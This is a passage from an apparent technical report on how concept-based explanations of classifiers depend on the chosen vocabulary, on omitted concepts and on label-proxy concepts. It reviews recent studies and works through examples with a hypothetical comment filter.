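Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) show how different two such compressions can be in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They ran the method on PRISM, a collection of people's preferences about conversations with language models, once with DeepSeek v3.1 and once with GPT-4o mini. The two constitutions reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of the choices in a held-out test set. DeepSeek's constitution includes expressing understanding of the user's concern and attending to relationships. GPT-4o mini's includes giving more detailed cleaning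 steps, offering advice on managing cash flow and not mentioning previous recipe failures.

Clifford and colleagues picked these two runs because their accuracies matched, so the example shows that such pairs of runs exist but not how common they are. With error rates of 34.3% and 34.0%, the two constitutions could in principle disagree on as many as 68.3% of the test pairs. Some of the difference between the lists may be noise, because a principle about recipe failures or cleaning can apply to so few conversations that a handful of examples could decide whether it makes the list. On another dataset, half of the principles selected with DeepSeek applied to no more than about 0.4% of the 520 training comparisons, or about two.

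Lists can also differ when the candidates, labels and scorer are the same. Clifford and colleagues chose 30 principles from a common pool in two ways. One procedure ranked each principle by its own record of correct and incorrect votes. The other added principles one at a time, each time taking the one that most improved the whole list's majority vote. On test data, majority votes over the two lists were about equally accurate, at 62.7% for the ranking and 61.5% for the step-by-step procedure. The ranking tended to select near-duplicates, such as several principles about giving specific and accurate detail, while the step-by-step procedure gave a more varied list. A reader of the ranked list could easily overestimate how much detail matters, because some of the repetition is one principle in different words.

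### The same list, scored or combined differently

Two explanations can also use the same wording and still differ, because an explanation depends on how the concepts are scored and how the scores are combined. Clifford and colleagues measured both effects, and two of their figures are easy to confuse because both are close to 73%.

The first test kept the same principles but changed how they were combined to predict people's choices. In one version, a language model read the whole list and decided. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two predictions agreed on 73.4% of comparisons, averaged over three datasets and six models. The language model was more accurate, at 64.5% against 60.7%. It could resolve conflicts between principles, but it could also apply preferences of its own that aren't in the list, so part of its accuracy doesn't come from the list.

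When two different language models applied the same principle to the same pair of responses, and both considered it relevant, they favoured the same response 72.2% of the time. After Clifford and colleagues filtered and rewrote the principles to make them clearer, the figure was 73.0%. One model asked twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. So a good part of the disagreement between models comes from individual models being inconsistent, and the remainder, about eight percentage points, reflects different readings of the same words.

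For the comment filter, this means two auditors could both publish a weight for "insults a person" but have measured different things. If one auditor's language model counts "only an idiot would park there" as an insult and the other's doesn't, the concept has the same name in both lists but different scores. Comparing the lists would show that the weights differ, but not why.

The form of the formula also matters. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree, which checks one principle at a time, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote of d principles exactly, when d is odd. With 29 principles, that is 16,384. The tree needs so many because the majority isn't settled until more than half of the votes are found on one side, and that can happen in very many ways. A tree small enough to read must therefore rely on a few principles, which would make it look as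 if only a few things matter even if people's choices follow from many weak considerations.

### Asking for the list again

The simplest way to change a vocabulary written by a language model is to ask the model for another. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this five times for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Each time, GPT-3.5 listed the important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. A program then removed long phrases, near-synonyms and concepts too similar to the name of a class.

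The researchers compared every pair of the five lists by matching concepts with similar meanings and dividing the number of matches by the number of distinct concepts in the two lists together. The average was 0.48. At that value, two lists of 100 concepts would share about 65, because each shared concept counts only once in the total. About a third of each list would have no counterpart in the other, even though the prompts, the model and the classes were all the same.

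Shi and colleagues compared the lists but did not train a model on each and compare the weights, so the result does not show whether the explanations would differ. The unmatched third could consist of minor concepts with weights close to zero. In a text counterpart, Ludan and colleagues' repeated runs on restaurant reviews, core concepts such as food and service returned in most runs. This may be an easy case, since people broadly agree on what restaurant reviews are about.

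### Vocabularies made of random phrases

A more extreme test replaces the concepts with phrases unrelated to the task. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) cites studies of image classifiers by Yan and colleagues (2023) and Shang and colleagues (2024), which found that random concepts can keep accuracy high if there are enough of them. The number needed is close to the number of values in each image's embedding.

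This follows from the same algebra that turned profanity's weight negative in the restated filter. These systems often score a concept by comparing the input's embedding with the embedding of the concept's name, so each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input's embedding. If there are as many independent scores as numbers in the embedding, a program can recover the whole embedding from the scores. A formula over the concept scores can then do anything that a formula over the embedding can, whatever the concepts are called.

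A miniature version of the comment filter shows how this happens. Suppose a system represents each comment by just two numbers, 1 or 0 for whether it insults a person and 1 or 0 for whether it uses profanity. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with no such tidy meanings. Suppose also that the phrase "mentions a bicycle" happens to have the embedding (1, 2), and "is about autumn" has (1, 1). The system scores a phrase by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

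| Comment | Embedding | "Mentions a bicycle" | "Is about autumn" | 3 × autumn − 1 × bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot." | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "The damn bus was late again." | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "Shut up, you damn fool." | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The last column matches the filter's scores exactly. In an explanation based on it, autumn would add three points and bicycles would subtract one, although none of the comments mentions either. An exact match doesn't prevent this error, because the scores still contain the information about insults and profanity under the wrong names.

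A person who scored the comments for bicycles would give every one a 0, and the formula would fail. Vocabularies are therefore most exposed to this problem when a program computes the scores from embeddings, as CB-LLM does when it prepares its training data, and less exposed when a person or a language model scores each text according to what the concept means. Having fewer concepts than embedding values also helps, because the scores then cannot hold all the information in the embedding. Wang and Paschke arrange the concepts in a tree, so that each step of a decision uses only a small group of them. They report that this reduces how much accuracy a model can gain from random concepts.

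Another common check is to limit how many concepts may contribute to a prediction. Shi and colleagues compared five bottleneck methods that used the same image model on four image datasets, with a limit of five concepts on average. The methods' average accuracies ranged from 18.9% to 71.1%. Such large differences suggest that the names match the scores better in some methods than in others, though the methods also differ in how they are trained.

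Shi and colleagues also tested whether the names in their own model meant anything. They raised the scores of the concepts labelled as present in each test image, and accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. When they shuffled the labels so that each one pointed to the wrong concept, accuracy was 81.08%. A random vocabulary should not produce this gain, because correcting the score for "mentions a bicycle" would help no more than correcting any other score. The improvement may be inflated. For training images, the labels came from an object detector that looked only for concepts listed for the image's true class. If the test labels were made the same way, the corrections revealed information about the true class.

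### Stable performance and stable content

In contrast to these results, *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) claims that its method, GRACE, is robust to the choice of vocabulary. GRACE breaks down the embedding of an image or video into a weighted set of concepts. The model that produces the embeddings stays fixed, so this kind of experiment could settle whether the choice of vocabulary matters.

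GRACE was tested on video with a list of 2,139 concepts, a list of 700, and a list of 414 that GPT-5.4 wrote with little knowledge of the videos. One task was to pick which of five clips matched a written description. Across the three lists, accuracy ranged from 80.3% to 82.1% when the clips came from different videos, and from 34.8% to 36.1% when they came from the same video, which is harder. These small differences support the claim that GRACE is robust to the choice of concepts on this task.

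Another task compared videos by their concept weights and checked the result against people's ratings of how similar the videos were. This task depends more directly on the explanation, and the vocabulary had more effect on it. The correlation with people's ratings was 56.3 out of 100 for the full list, 52.3 for GPT-5.4's list and 51.0 for the 700 concepts. It fell to 42.1 when Peirone and colleagues cut the full list to 79 concepts meant to retain much of its content.

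Both tasks measure how well the method performs with each list, not whether the lists lead to the same conclusions about a given video. Performance can stay the same while the content changes completely, as in the formula about autumn and bicycles. Even the correlation with people's ratings only shows that similar videos get similar weights, which could be true in each of two vocabularies that share no concepts.

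In the same paper, GRACE's most active concept for images of rickshaws was "tokyo", and several place names were active for volcanoes. Peirone and colleagues read this as evidence of a strong association between objects and locations. The vocabulary came from image captions, which happened to contain place names. With a vocabulary that had none, the explanation could not have shown this association, even if the model and its accuracy were the same. The concept "casio g" was active for digital watches, cassette players and oscilloscopes. It may have stood in for something like "has a digital display", if the vocabulary had no better match.

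Most of this evidence concerns images and video, and the text studies are narrower. Wedgwood and colleagues kept their judges fixed and changed the features, but counted how many features could be named without comparing the names. Findeis and colleagues and Clifford and colleagues explained fixed human choices, and the comparison between DeepSeek's and GPT-4o mini's lists rests on one selected pair of runs. Gajcin and colleagues explained the same harm judge with concepts and with individual words, and reported how faithful each explanation was. None of these studies tested whether auditors given different concept vocabularies reach the same conclusions about the same text model.

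It is reasonable to expect the image results to carry over to text, because the algebra behind random concepts does not depend on what the embedding represents, and a concept's frequency can change between forums as easily as between photograph collections. One difference is that a language model can read a comment and score "insults a person" by its meaning, which should help the scores match the concepts' names. But concepts in text are often matters of interpretation, and the figures from Clifford and colleagues suggest that different language models will interpret the same concept differently.

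An auditor with access to the comment filter could run the missing experiment fairly easily. Two language models would each write a vocabulary, and one scorer would apply both to the same few thousand comments, so that differences in scoring aren't confused with differences between the vocabularies. The auditor would fit a formula to the filter's scores for each vocabulary, refit both on fresh samples to rule out chance, and then run the edited-text test on a few hundred comments.

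## Concepts missing from the list

If "insults a person" had different weights under the two vocabularies in that experiment, one likely cause would be a concept that only one of them contains. When a vocabulary lacks a property that affects the model's output, the fit attributes part of that property's effect to any listed concept that tends to occur with it. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias, and the absent property is a missing confounder. Leaving out a property that doesn't affect the output, or that is uncorrelated with every listed concept, does not distort the weights.

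### How large the error is

Suppose a model's score depends on two concepts,

score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂

and the auditor's list contains only c₁. In any collection of texts, the missing concept c₂ equals the part that a straight line predicts from c₁, plus a remainder:

c₂ = a + d·c₁ + r

Here a is a constant and d is the slope of the missing concept on the listed one. The remainder r averages zero and has no correlation with c₁. For concepts scored 1 or 0, d is the share of texts with the missing concept among those that have the listed one, minus the share among those that lack it. Substituting for c₂ gives

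score = (b + w₂a) + (w₁ + w₂d)·c₁ + w₂r

Since r has no correlation with c₁, it does not affect the slope that least squares finds, and so

reported weight = w₁ + w₂d

The reported weight is the true weight w₁ plus the missing concept's weight w₂ times the slope d. More texts do not help, because the estimate then approaches w₁ + w₂d, not w₁.

The original filter scores 2 × "insults a person" + 1 × "uses profanity". Suppose that half of all comments insult somebody, and that 60% of the insulting comments and 20% of the others contain profanity. An auditor whose list has only insults reports a weight of 2 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.4, where 0.4 is the difference between the two profanity rates. Of the comments with profanity, 75% insult somebody, against 33% of those without it, so an auditor whose list has only profanity reports a weight of 1 + 2 × 0.42, or about 1.83. Comparing the two reports makes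 profanity look about three-quarters as important as insults, although it adds half as many points.

The error can also hide a real effect. A filter might add 0.3 for an insult and subtract 0.6 when the comment is about a politician. If 70% of insulting comments and 20% of the others are about politicians, and that concept is missing from the list, the reported weight on insults is 0.3 − 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.

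### A filter that ignores insults

Suppose the website replaces its filter with one whose score is 0.2 + 0.6 × "mentions an identity group", such as a nationality or religion. Insults don't affect the new score. "I'm Welsh and I loved this article" gets 0.8, and "You are an idiot" gets 0.2. The auditor doesn't know this and has only "insults a person" on the list. Half of the site's comments are insulting. Of those, 70% mention an identity group, compared with 20% of the other comments.

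The formula gives insults a weight of 0 + 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.30, although their true weight is 0. The fit predicts 0.62 for insulting comments and 0.32 for the rest. These predictions have a variance of 0.0225, compared with 0.0891 for the filter's actual scores, so the explanation accounts for about 25% of the variance in the scores. An auditor who saw that figure would probably look for further concepts.

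On a site where 95% of insulting comments and 5% of the others mention a group, the auditor has less reason to look for a missing concept. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that the filter removes comments that score 0.5 or more and that the auditor applies the same threshold to the predictions.

| | First site | Nastier site |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting comments that mention a group | 70% | 95% |
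| Other comments that mention a group | 20% | 5% |
| True weight of "insults a person" | 0 | 0 |
| Reported weight | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Variance explained | 25% | 81% |
| Removal decisions matched | 75% | 95% |

The better insults work as a proxy for group mentions, the more convincing the wrong explanation becomes. On the nastier site, the one-concept list would barely pass CT-CBM's 95% test for completeness. The calculation is the same whether someone forgot the identity-group concept or left it out on purpose.

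An auditor who doesn't know which concept is missing can still work out how strong it would have to be to account for the whole weight of 0.54. The slope between two yes-or-no concepts cannot exceed 1, so a single missing yes-or-no concept would need a weight of at least 0.54. Several weaker ones could also account for it together. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, use a more general version of this reasoning to bound how badly a language model might perform on new kinds of text. Their bound grows with the explanatory power of the omitted variables, which nobody can measure directly, so they suggest judging plausible values by comparison with variables in the data.

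Lin and colleagues also separate variables outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, from information that is in the text but gets lost when a model turns the text into numbers. This distinction helps an auditor decide where to look for a missing confounder. If the filter receives only the comment, anything that changes its score must be in the comment. But when the auditor is explaining the moderators' decisions, the confounder could also be something outside the comment, such as the commenter's history of warnings.

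### Why random assignment is not enough

The usual remedy for confounding is a randomised experiment. For example, the website could assign comments to its moderators at random and compare how often they remove insulting and non-insulting comments. This rules out stricter moderators having happened to get the insulting comments, but insults and group mentions still occur together in the comments.

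Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, study this problem in experiments where people read randomly assigned texts and researchers want to estimate the effect of one property of the texts. They find that random assignment alone cannot identify this effect, because unmeasured properties may be correlated with the one of interest. Researchers also need assumptions like those that rule out omitted-variable bias in observational data. In the formula above, either w₂ or d must be zero for every unmeasured property.

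Discovering the properties from the texts adds a further difficulty. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) argue in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* that nearly all causal claims about texts depend on some simplified representation of them, and that estimating the representation can make an effect impossible to identify or lead to overfitting. The lists that language models write after reading labelled examples are such representations.

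### The causal concept effect

The remaining option is to change the concept in the text and run the model again. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that predicts the sentiment of news articles. Articles about a controversial politician also tend to contain strong adjectives. An explanation based on correlations might link the politician's name to negative predictions and suggest political bias, even though the classifier may be responding only to the adjectives.

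The quantity that separates these cases is the causal concept effect, the average change in a model's output when one concept in the text is changed and the rest is held as the causal model of the text prescribes. Feder and colleagues take it from work on images by Goyal, Shalit and Kim. For a yes-or-no concept C, it is

effect of C = E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)]

where f(X) is the model's output for text X and E is the average over texts. The notation do(C = 1) means that somebody sets the concept to 1, as opposed to picking out texts where it already is 1. On the first site, picking out comments gives an average of 0.62 for the insulting ones and 0.32 for the rest, a difference of 0.30. Setting the concept gives 0, because adding or removing an insult never changes the second filter's score.

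To measure the effect of an insult, somebody has to write a version of the comment without it. An editor could change "The Welsh idiots upstairs are singing again" to "The Welsh couple upstairs are singing again." The filter gives both 0.8, so the insult's effect in this comment is 0. Averaging such differences over many pairs estimates the causal concept effect. But if the editor writes "The neighbours are singing again", the mention of the group disappears too and the score falls by 0.6. The estimate then attributes the effect of mentioning the group to the insult, the error that the edit was meant to avoid.

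Writing such pairs automatically was hard in 2020, so Feder and colleagues changed the model's internal representation of the text instead. They continued training a copy of BERT with two added tasks, one designed to remove information about the concept under study and the other to preserve information about chosen "control" concepts. They then estimated the concept's effect by comparing predictions from the original and altered representations. The method therefore also needs a list of concepts. Feder and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always clear which concepts generate a text, and that the choice of controls depends on one's model of the world.

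In *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making*, a small study of a diagnostic model, Romanus, Jordan and Shetty (2025) applied CausaLM without control concepts to keep the project simple. They estimated the effect of "chest pain" on the predicted probability of bronchitis at 0.27, while a plain comparison of records with and without chest pain gave 0.08, so the choice of method can matter a great deal. But removing chest pain from the representation may also have removed symptoms that accompany it, and neither estimate can be verified without edited records to test against.

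A concept can also enter an explanation through a correlation among words. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* with the phrase "hot mess". Because "hot" often occurs with "mess", an explanation of a film-review classifier might include a concept like "weather", although removing it changes nothing. Their system looks for concepts whose removal has a large effect. When they explained how Llama, an open language model, sorted news stories by topic, removing one of the system's concepts changed the accuracy of the reconstructed predictions by 27.8 percentage points on average, against 2.8 for an older method. The comparison favors the new system, since they trained it to make such changes large. They also removed the concepts from a reconstruction of the model's internal state, not from the text.

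### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) compares explanation methods on edited texts. Crowdworkers rewrote each of 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews so that only one aspect changed, either food, service, ambiance or noise. Each aspect could be positive, negative or unmentioned. One simplified example changes "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" so that the lobster is terrible. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts, each given a star rating by five people. For 99% of the edits, most of the people who checked the text agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

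The explained model was a version of BERT trained to predict star ratings. Changing the food from negative to positive raised the model's predicted rating by an average of 1.90 stars and people's ratings by 1.84. For service, the figures were 1.42 and 0.98. Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned, though the effect of service on the model's ratings was about 45% larger than its effect on people's.

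Each explanation method was then used to predict how the model's output would change for every edited pair. Six published methods were tested, including CausaLM. The simplest, CONEXP, takes the difference between the average outputs for reviews with and without the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this equals the weight the concept would get if it were the only one on the list. S-Learner fits a logistic regression to the scores on all four aspects and is the method most similar to the auditor's surrogate. Abraham and colleagues added a crude form of matching as a baseline. To predict the effect of editing a review to make the food bad, it finds another review with bad food and the same labels on the other three aspects, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews.

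The baseline did best. Only S-Learner and INLP, which erases a concept from the model's internal representation, also reached the top score on any of the three error measures. Matching and S-Learner both outperformed CONEXP, as one would expect from omitted-variable bias, since they account for the other three aspects and CONEXP ignores them.

Unlike matching on labels, edited pairs protect against confounders that are missing from the list. If a review complains about the price, its edited version normally still does, even if price is not on the list. A matched review agrees only on the four listed aspects and may differ in everything else. Matching still did well, probably because these aspects cover most of what decides a star rating. Matching would be riskier for online comments, where nobody has such a list to start from. Edited pairs may also differ in unlisted properties, because many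 of the crowdworkers had to rewrite a large part of the review to reach their goal.

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) trains a second model to imitate the black box on both original texts and approximate edited versions, and uses it to explain the black box. The second model's fit therefore depends partly on how the black box's output changes when a concept changes.

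### Counterfactuals from a causal model

An edited review reflects one person's idea of how the review would differ if the food had been bad. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) wanted a reference that did not depend on such judgements, so they specified a causal model first and generated the texts from it.

One of their three datasets consists of invented interviews between a nurse and a personnel officer, and the model being explained predicts whether the nurse will experience violence at work. Equations with some random noise determine each concept. For example, department depends partly on gender and race, and seniority depends on gender, race, age, years in nursing and type of licence. GPT-4o turns the resulting values into an interview, using a persona and a conversation template drawn separately. To produce the counterfactual version, the program changes one concept,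 recalculates every concept that depends on it using the same random noise, and has GPT-4o write a new interview with the same persona and template. In one example, changing a nurse's gender from male to female also moves the nurse from a psychiatric ward to intensive care, because the equations link department to gender.

The other datasets are medical forum posts, from which a model predicts a disease, and personal statements by job applicants, from which it predicts how good the applicant is. Toker and colleagues explained five models on each dataset: three they had trained for the task and two general language models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. They tested eight methods, seven of which explain individual predictions. They evaluated the methods on two measures: the distance between the predicted and actual change in the output, and how often a method correctly identifies which of two concept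 changes has the larger effect on the probability of a label, which they call order-faithfulness.

| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Order-faithfulness (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Match on embeddings from a model trained for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Match on predicted probabilities of the concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Match on predicted values of the concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match on general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
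| Match on embeddings from an untrained-for-the-task encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Language model writes the edited text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the model's internals (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The winning method looks for texts that have the desired value of the concept under study and are otherwise similar according to a network trained on the same prediction task. Because it doesn't match on a list of concepts, it may account for properties that matter for the prediction but have no name in the vocabulary. The matching network was a DeBERTa encoder, and the method's error was 0.16 when the explained model was also a DeBERTa trained on the task, but 0.48 when it was GPT-4o. An outside auditor may not have a matching network that similar to the explained model.

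The poor result for texts edited by a language model reverses that of Gat and colleagues (2023), who found this method the best on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models edit much as the crowdworkers did, so the method's success on the reviews reflected its resemblance to human editing. That is plausible, but their test slightly understated the method's performance. They compared four instructions for the editing model and chose the one they report as the best, which fixes the confounders and lets the target concept's consequences vary. In their own results, however, the instruction to keep every other concept fixed had a lower error, 0.54 against 0.57, and better ordering. The difference is too small to have changed which method performed best.

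Even the best method confuses related concepts. In the interviews, the three concepts with the largest actual effect on one trained model were gender, department and age. The best matching method listed gender, seniority and age, so an auditor who relied on it would have told the hospital to look at seniority instead of department.

### Removing the confounding by calculation

Edited texts require access to the model and someone to write them. In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) instead propose using the labels to correct the concept scores. They note that in a dataset of bird photographs with 312 concepts, 112 are easier to predict from the photograph than from the species. One explanation is that something in the picture unrelated to the species affects both the image and the concept scores.

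Bahadori and Heckerman's remedy borrows from instrumental variables, a technique from economics that uses a variable unrelated to the confounder to isolate the unconfounded part of a relationship. Here the label is that variable. They replace each concept score with the average score for texts or images with the same label, train a network to predict these averages from the input, and then predict the label from the network's output. This could help if, for example, a careless scorer marks long comments as insulting and length has nothing to do with removal. Long comments are then equally common among removed and surviving comments, so averaging within each group cancels the effect of length. In simulations where they knew the true concepts, their corrected scores were closer to the truth than ordinary ones, and the error in the ordinary ones did not shrink with more data.

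The correction assumes that the confounder is unrelated to the label. The justification is a causal model in which the label produces the concepts and the concepts produce the image, as a bird's species produces its plumage. In a comment filter, the text produces the decision instead, and a missing confounder affects that decision by definition.

The correction makes the explanation of the second filter worse. On the first site, 78% of the comments that the filter scores 0.8 are insulting, as are 27% of those it scores 0.2. The method replaces each comment's insult score with one of these averages, 0.78 when the filter's output is high and 0.27 when it is low. A fit on the new scores explains 100% of the variance and gives "insults a person" a weight of about 1.19, even though the filter ignores insults. The corrected concept duplicates the output, much as a label-proxy concept does from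 the start. Bahadori and Heckerman do not claim that the method works outside their assumptions, but a user with a black box cannot check from the scores whether those assumptions hold.

### Whether a longer list solves the problem

Adding a missing concept can correct an explanation. If the auditor adds "mentions an identity group" to the list, the fit gives it a weight of 0.6, the weight on insults drops to 0, and the explanation is exact. Longer lists often help for this reason, and vocabularies of several hundred concepts are easy to produce. But adding a concept can also make a correct weight wrong.

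This can happen when the new concept is a common effect of a listed concept and a missing one. Suppose the second filter runs on a third site, where insults and group mentions are unrelated and each occurs in half of the comments. A list with only "insults a person" now gives the correct weight of 0, and explains nothing. To improve it, the auditor adds "likely to start an argument", which the scorer marks as 1 whenever a comment either insults somebody or mentions a group. The four kinds of comment are equally common:

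| Comment | Insults a person | Likely to start an argument | Filter's score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insult, no group | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Group only | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Insult only | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Insult and group | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Least squares gives 0.2 + 0.6 × "likely to start an argument" − 0.3 × "insults a person". The variance explained rises from 0% to 50%, but the weight on insults moves from the correct 0 to −0.3, as if insults lowered the filter's output. Among comments likely to start an argument, all of those without an insult mention a group, but only half of those with an insult do. So once the formula includes the new concept, an insult indicates that the comment is less likely to mention a group. An auditor who adds concepts as long as the fit improves would keep the new concept.

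Adding a concept can also mislead when a listed concept affects the output through it. Suppose the auditor wants to know how much anger raises the score of the original filter. 80% of angry comments and 10% of calm ones contain an insult, while profanity is equally common in both. With only "is written in anger" on the list, its weight is 2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.4. After the auditor adds "insults a person", the weight on anger falls to 0. Both weights are correct, because anger raises the score by 1.4 points in total, entirely through insults. The arithmetic is the same as for a missing confounder, but here the extra term w₂d is the effect the auditor wanted to measure.

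In LIBERTy's dataset of job applications, gender affects how good the applicant is only through steps such as education and work experience. When Toker and colleagues simulated a change of gender and its consequences, the probabilities of the possible ratings shifted by a total of 0.369. An explanation that listed all of those steps would give gender a weight near zero, and a reader could easily conclude that gender makes no difference.

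An auditor who can run the filter can detect the false reward for insults by deleting the insults from some comments and finding that the scores stay the same. The auditor can't answer the question about anger with a similar edit, because they must first decide whether a calm version of "You are an idiot" may still contain the word "idiot".

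## Concepts that restate the label

A label-proxy concept is one whose meaning largely restates the label it should explain. Adding "likely to start an argument" to the auditor's list moved a correct weight away from zero. A concept even closer to the filter's verdict can take over the whole explanation.

Suppose the auditor of the original filter, which scores 2 × "insults a person" + 1 × "uses profanity", adds the concept "how unacceptable the comment is". A language model rates each comment from 0 to 3, and its ratings equal the filter's scores. The formula 1 × "how unacceptable" then fits perfectly, but so do the old formula and any blend of the two, because the new concept is an exact mixture of the old ones. Many programs break the tie with a penalty on the total size of the weights. The old formula's weights add up to 3 and the new one's to 1, so the program gives "how unacceptable"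 a weight of 1 and the other two concepts a weight of 0. A real filter's scores are never an exact mixture of two concepts, so if the ratings equaled those scores, least squares would give the other two a weight of 0 even without a penalty.

The new explanation has perfect fidelity and passes the edited-text test. If the auditor deletes "damn" from "Shut up, you damn fool", the language model lowers its rating from 3 to 2, and the formula correctly predicts the filter's new score. But somebody whose comment was removed learns only that it was unacceptable, not which word to change. To explain why the filter removes comments, we would still have to explain why the language model rates them as unacceptable.

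### A proxy with errors

Ratings that match the filter exactly are unlikely. The effect of less exact ratings depends on what else is missing from the list. If insults and profanity fully determine the score and both are listed, an imprecise rating adds nothing and gets a weight of 0. Suppose instead that the filter also adds 1 point for advertising, which the auditor has not listed. Insults, profanity and advertising each occur in half of the comments, independently of one another. The rating reflects all three, plus random errors. Least squares then gives the rating a weight of

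k = V_missing / (V_missing + V_error)

V_missing is the variance in the score that the other listed concepts don't explain, here 0.25, and V_error is the variance of the rating's errors. Every other weight shrinks to (1 − k) times its previous value.

| Rating is too high or too low by | Insults a person | Uses profanity | How unacceptable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (not in the list) | 2 | 1 | – | 83% |
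| 1 point | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 87% |
| 0.5 points | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 0.25 points | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 97% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The fit improves down the table while the weights on the two informative concepts shrink toward zero. The ratio between those weights stays at two to one. An auditor can therefore check whether a new concept shrinks all the other weights by about the same proportion. If it does, it probably restates the label.

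The ratio stays the same only because the language model and the filter score insults and swear words in the same proportion. If the language model counted an insult as 3 points and its errors were 0.25 points, the weight on insults would be 2 − 3 × 0.8 = −0.4, while the weight on profanity would still be 0.2. A reader could conclude that insulting somebody helps a comment stay up.

### Leakage and circular annotation

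Two other faults also produce a good fit that explains little. One is leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about the label beyond what the concept's name means, even though the concept may be well chosen. The other is circular annotation, a source of leakage in which the language model that scores the concepts first predicts the label and then gives scores to match.

For example, a language model might guess whether each comment will be removed, and then mark "uses profanity" for every comment that it expects to go:

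| Comment | Filter's decision | Profanity, scored from the words | Profanity, scored to match the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot." | removed | 0 | 1 |
| "The damn bus was late again." | stays | 1 | 0 |
| "Shut up, you damn fool." | removed | 1 | 1 |

The rule "remove comments that use profanity" matches all three decisions with the scores in the last column, but only one with the correct scores. "Uses profanity" is a good concept for a comment filter, so an auditor could not find the problem by reading the published list. They would have to check the scores, for instance by asking the language model to quote the swear word in "You are an idiot."

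Papers use different terms for this kind of concept. Ludan and colleagues call a concept leaky if it directly performs the labelling task. This report calls such a concept a label proxy.

### Proxies in published lists

When Ludan and colleagues' system discovered the concept "Customer Recommendation" in Yelp reviews, its error in predicting the star rating fell sharply. In their worked example with restaurant reviews, this concept and "Food Quality" are the two most important. Whether a customer recommends a place and how many stars they give it reflect the same overall opinion, so a reader learns from the concept's large weight that people give more stars to restaurants they would recommend. "Mention of Overpricing", which names something a restaurant could change, barely improved the predictions.

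Three of the researchers rated the concepts their system had produced for six datasets. On average, they judged 15% leaky and 25% redundant, meaning that those concepts repeated another one. The concepts for sentiment in poems were the worst, with high rates of nearly every fault. The main fault in the hate speech list was redundancy. The 15% figure ignores the concepts' weights, so leaky concepts could account for a much larger share of an explanation. The raters were also judging their own system, and outsiders might have been stricter.

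The procedure favours concepts that restate the label, because it keeps concepts that improve prediction and none improves it more. CT-CBM's stopping rule would also favour them, since a list containing only a good proxy for the label would count as complete.

In fake news detection, scoring a concept by proxy can make the annotation circular. When GPT-4 scores "Fact Checking" with nothing to check the story against, it can only go by how the story reads, so its score may be a guess at the label.

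### How close is too close

A definition based on meaning leaves borderline cases. "Expresses disappointment" is close in meaning to a negative review, but either can occur without the other. A customer may be disappointed that the terrace was closed and still give the meal five stars, and another may leave one star for a place they expected to be bad. The concept is informative if the scorer looks for disappointment in the reviewer's words, but becomes a proxy for the label if the scorer marks it whenever the tone is negative. Even when the concept is scored well, disappointment is a step between the bad meal and the low rating, so it will take some of the weight of "food quality", as "insults a person" did with anger.

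Whether the concept "meets the diagnostic criteria" is informative depends on what the label records. If the label means that a patient meets the criteria, the concept adds nothing. But if the label is the diagnosis a doctor wrote down, a weight well below its maximum shows that doctors often depart from the criteria. The individual criteria, such as low mood for two weeks, would be more informative in either case, because they can show which ones doctors disregard.

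The elements of a crime are closer to a definition, but they still make a good explanation. In English law, theft requires that somebody dishonestly takes property that belongs to another person and intends to keep it for good. Each element is necessary for a conviction, and together they are enough for one, at least on paper. Insults and profanity together also determine the comment filter's score, so this can't be an objection to the list. A court can settle who owned a bicycle without deciding whether the defendant stole it. An element such as "acted as a thief" would fail, because nobody could score it without first reaching a verdict.

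This suggests testing whether someone could score the concept without first deciding the label. "Insults a person" passes this test, while "how unacceptable the comment is" fails. A concept can pass even if it matches the label on every actual text. If every removed comment on a site contains an insult, "insults a person" is still an informative explanation of why the filter removed them.

A concept that fails the test can still be useful outside the list. If the website's own moderators rate how unacceptable each comment is, without seeing the filter's scores, and their ratings agree closely with those scores, then the filter matches the moderators' standards. The auditor can report this finding about the filter's quality beside the explanation, where it won't take weight away from the concept of insults.

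### Measuring leakage

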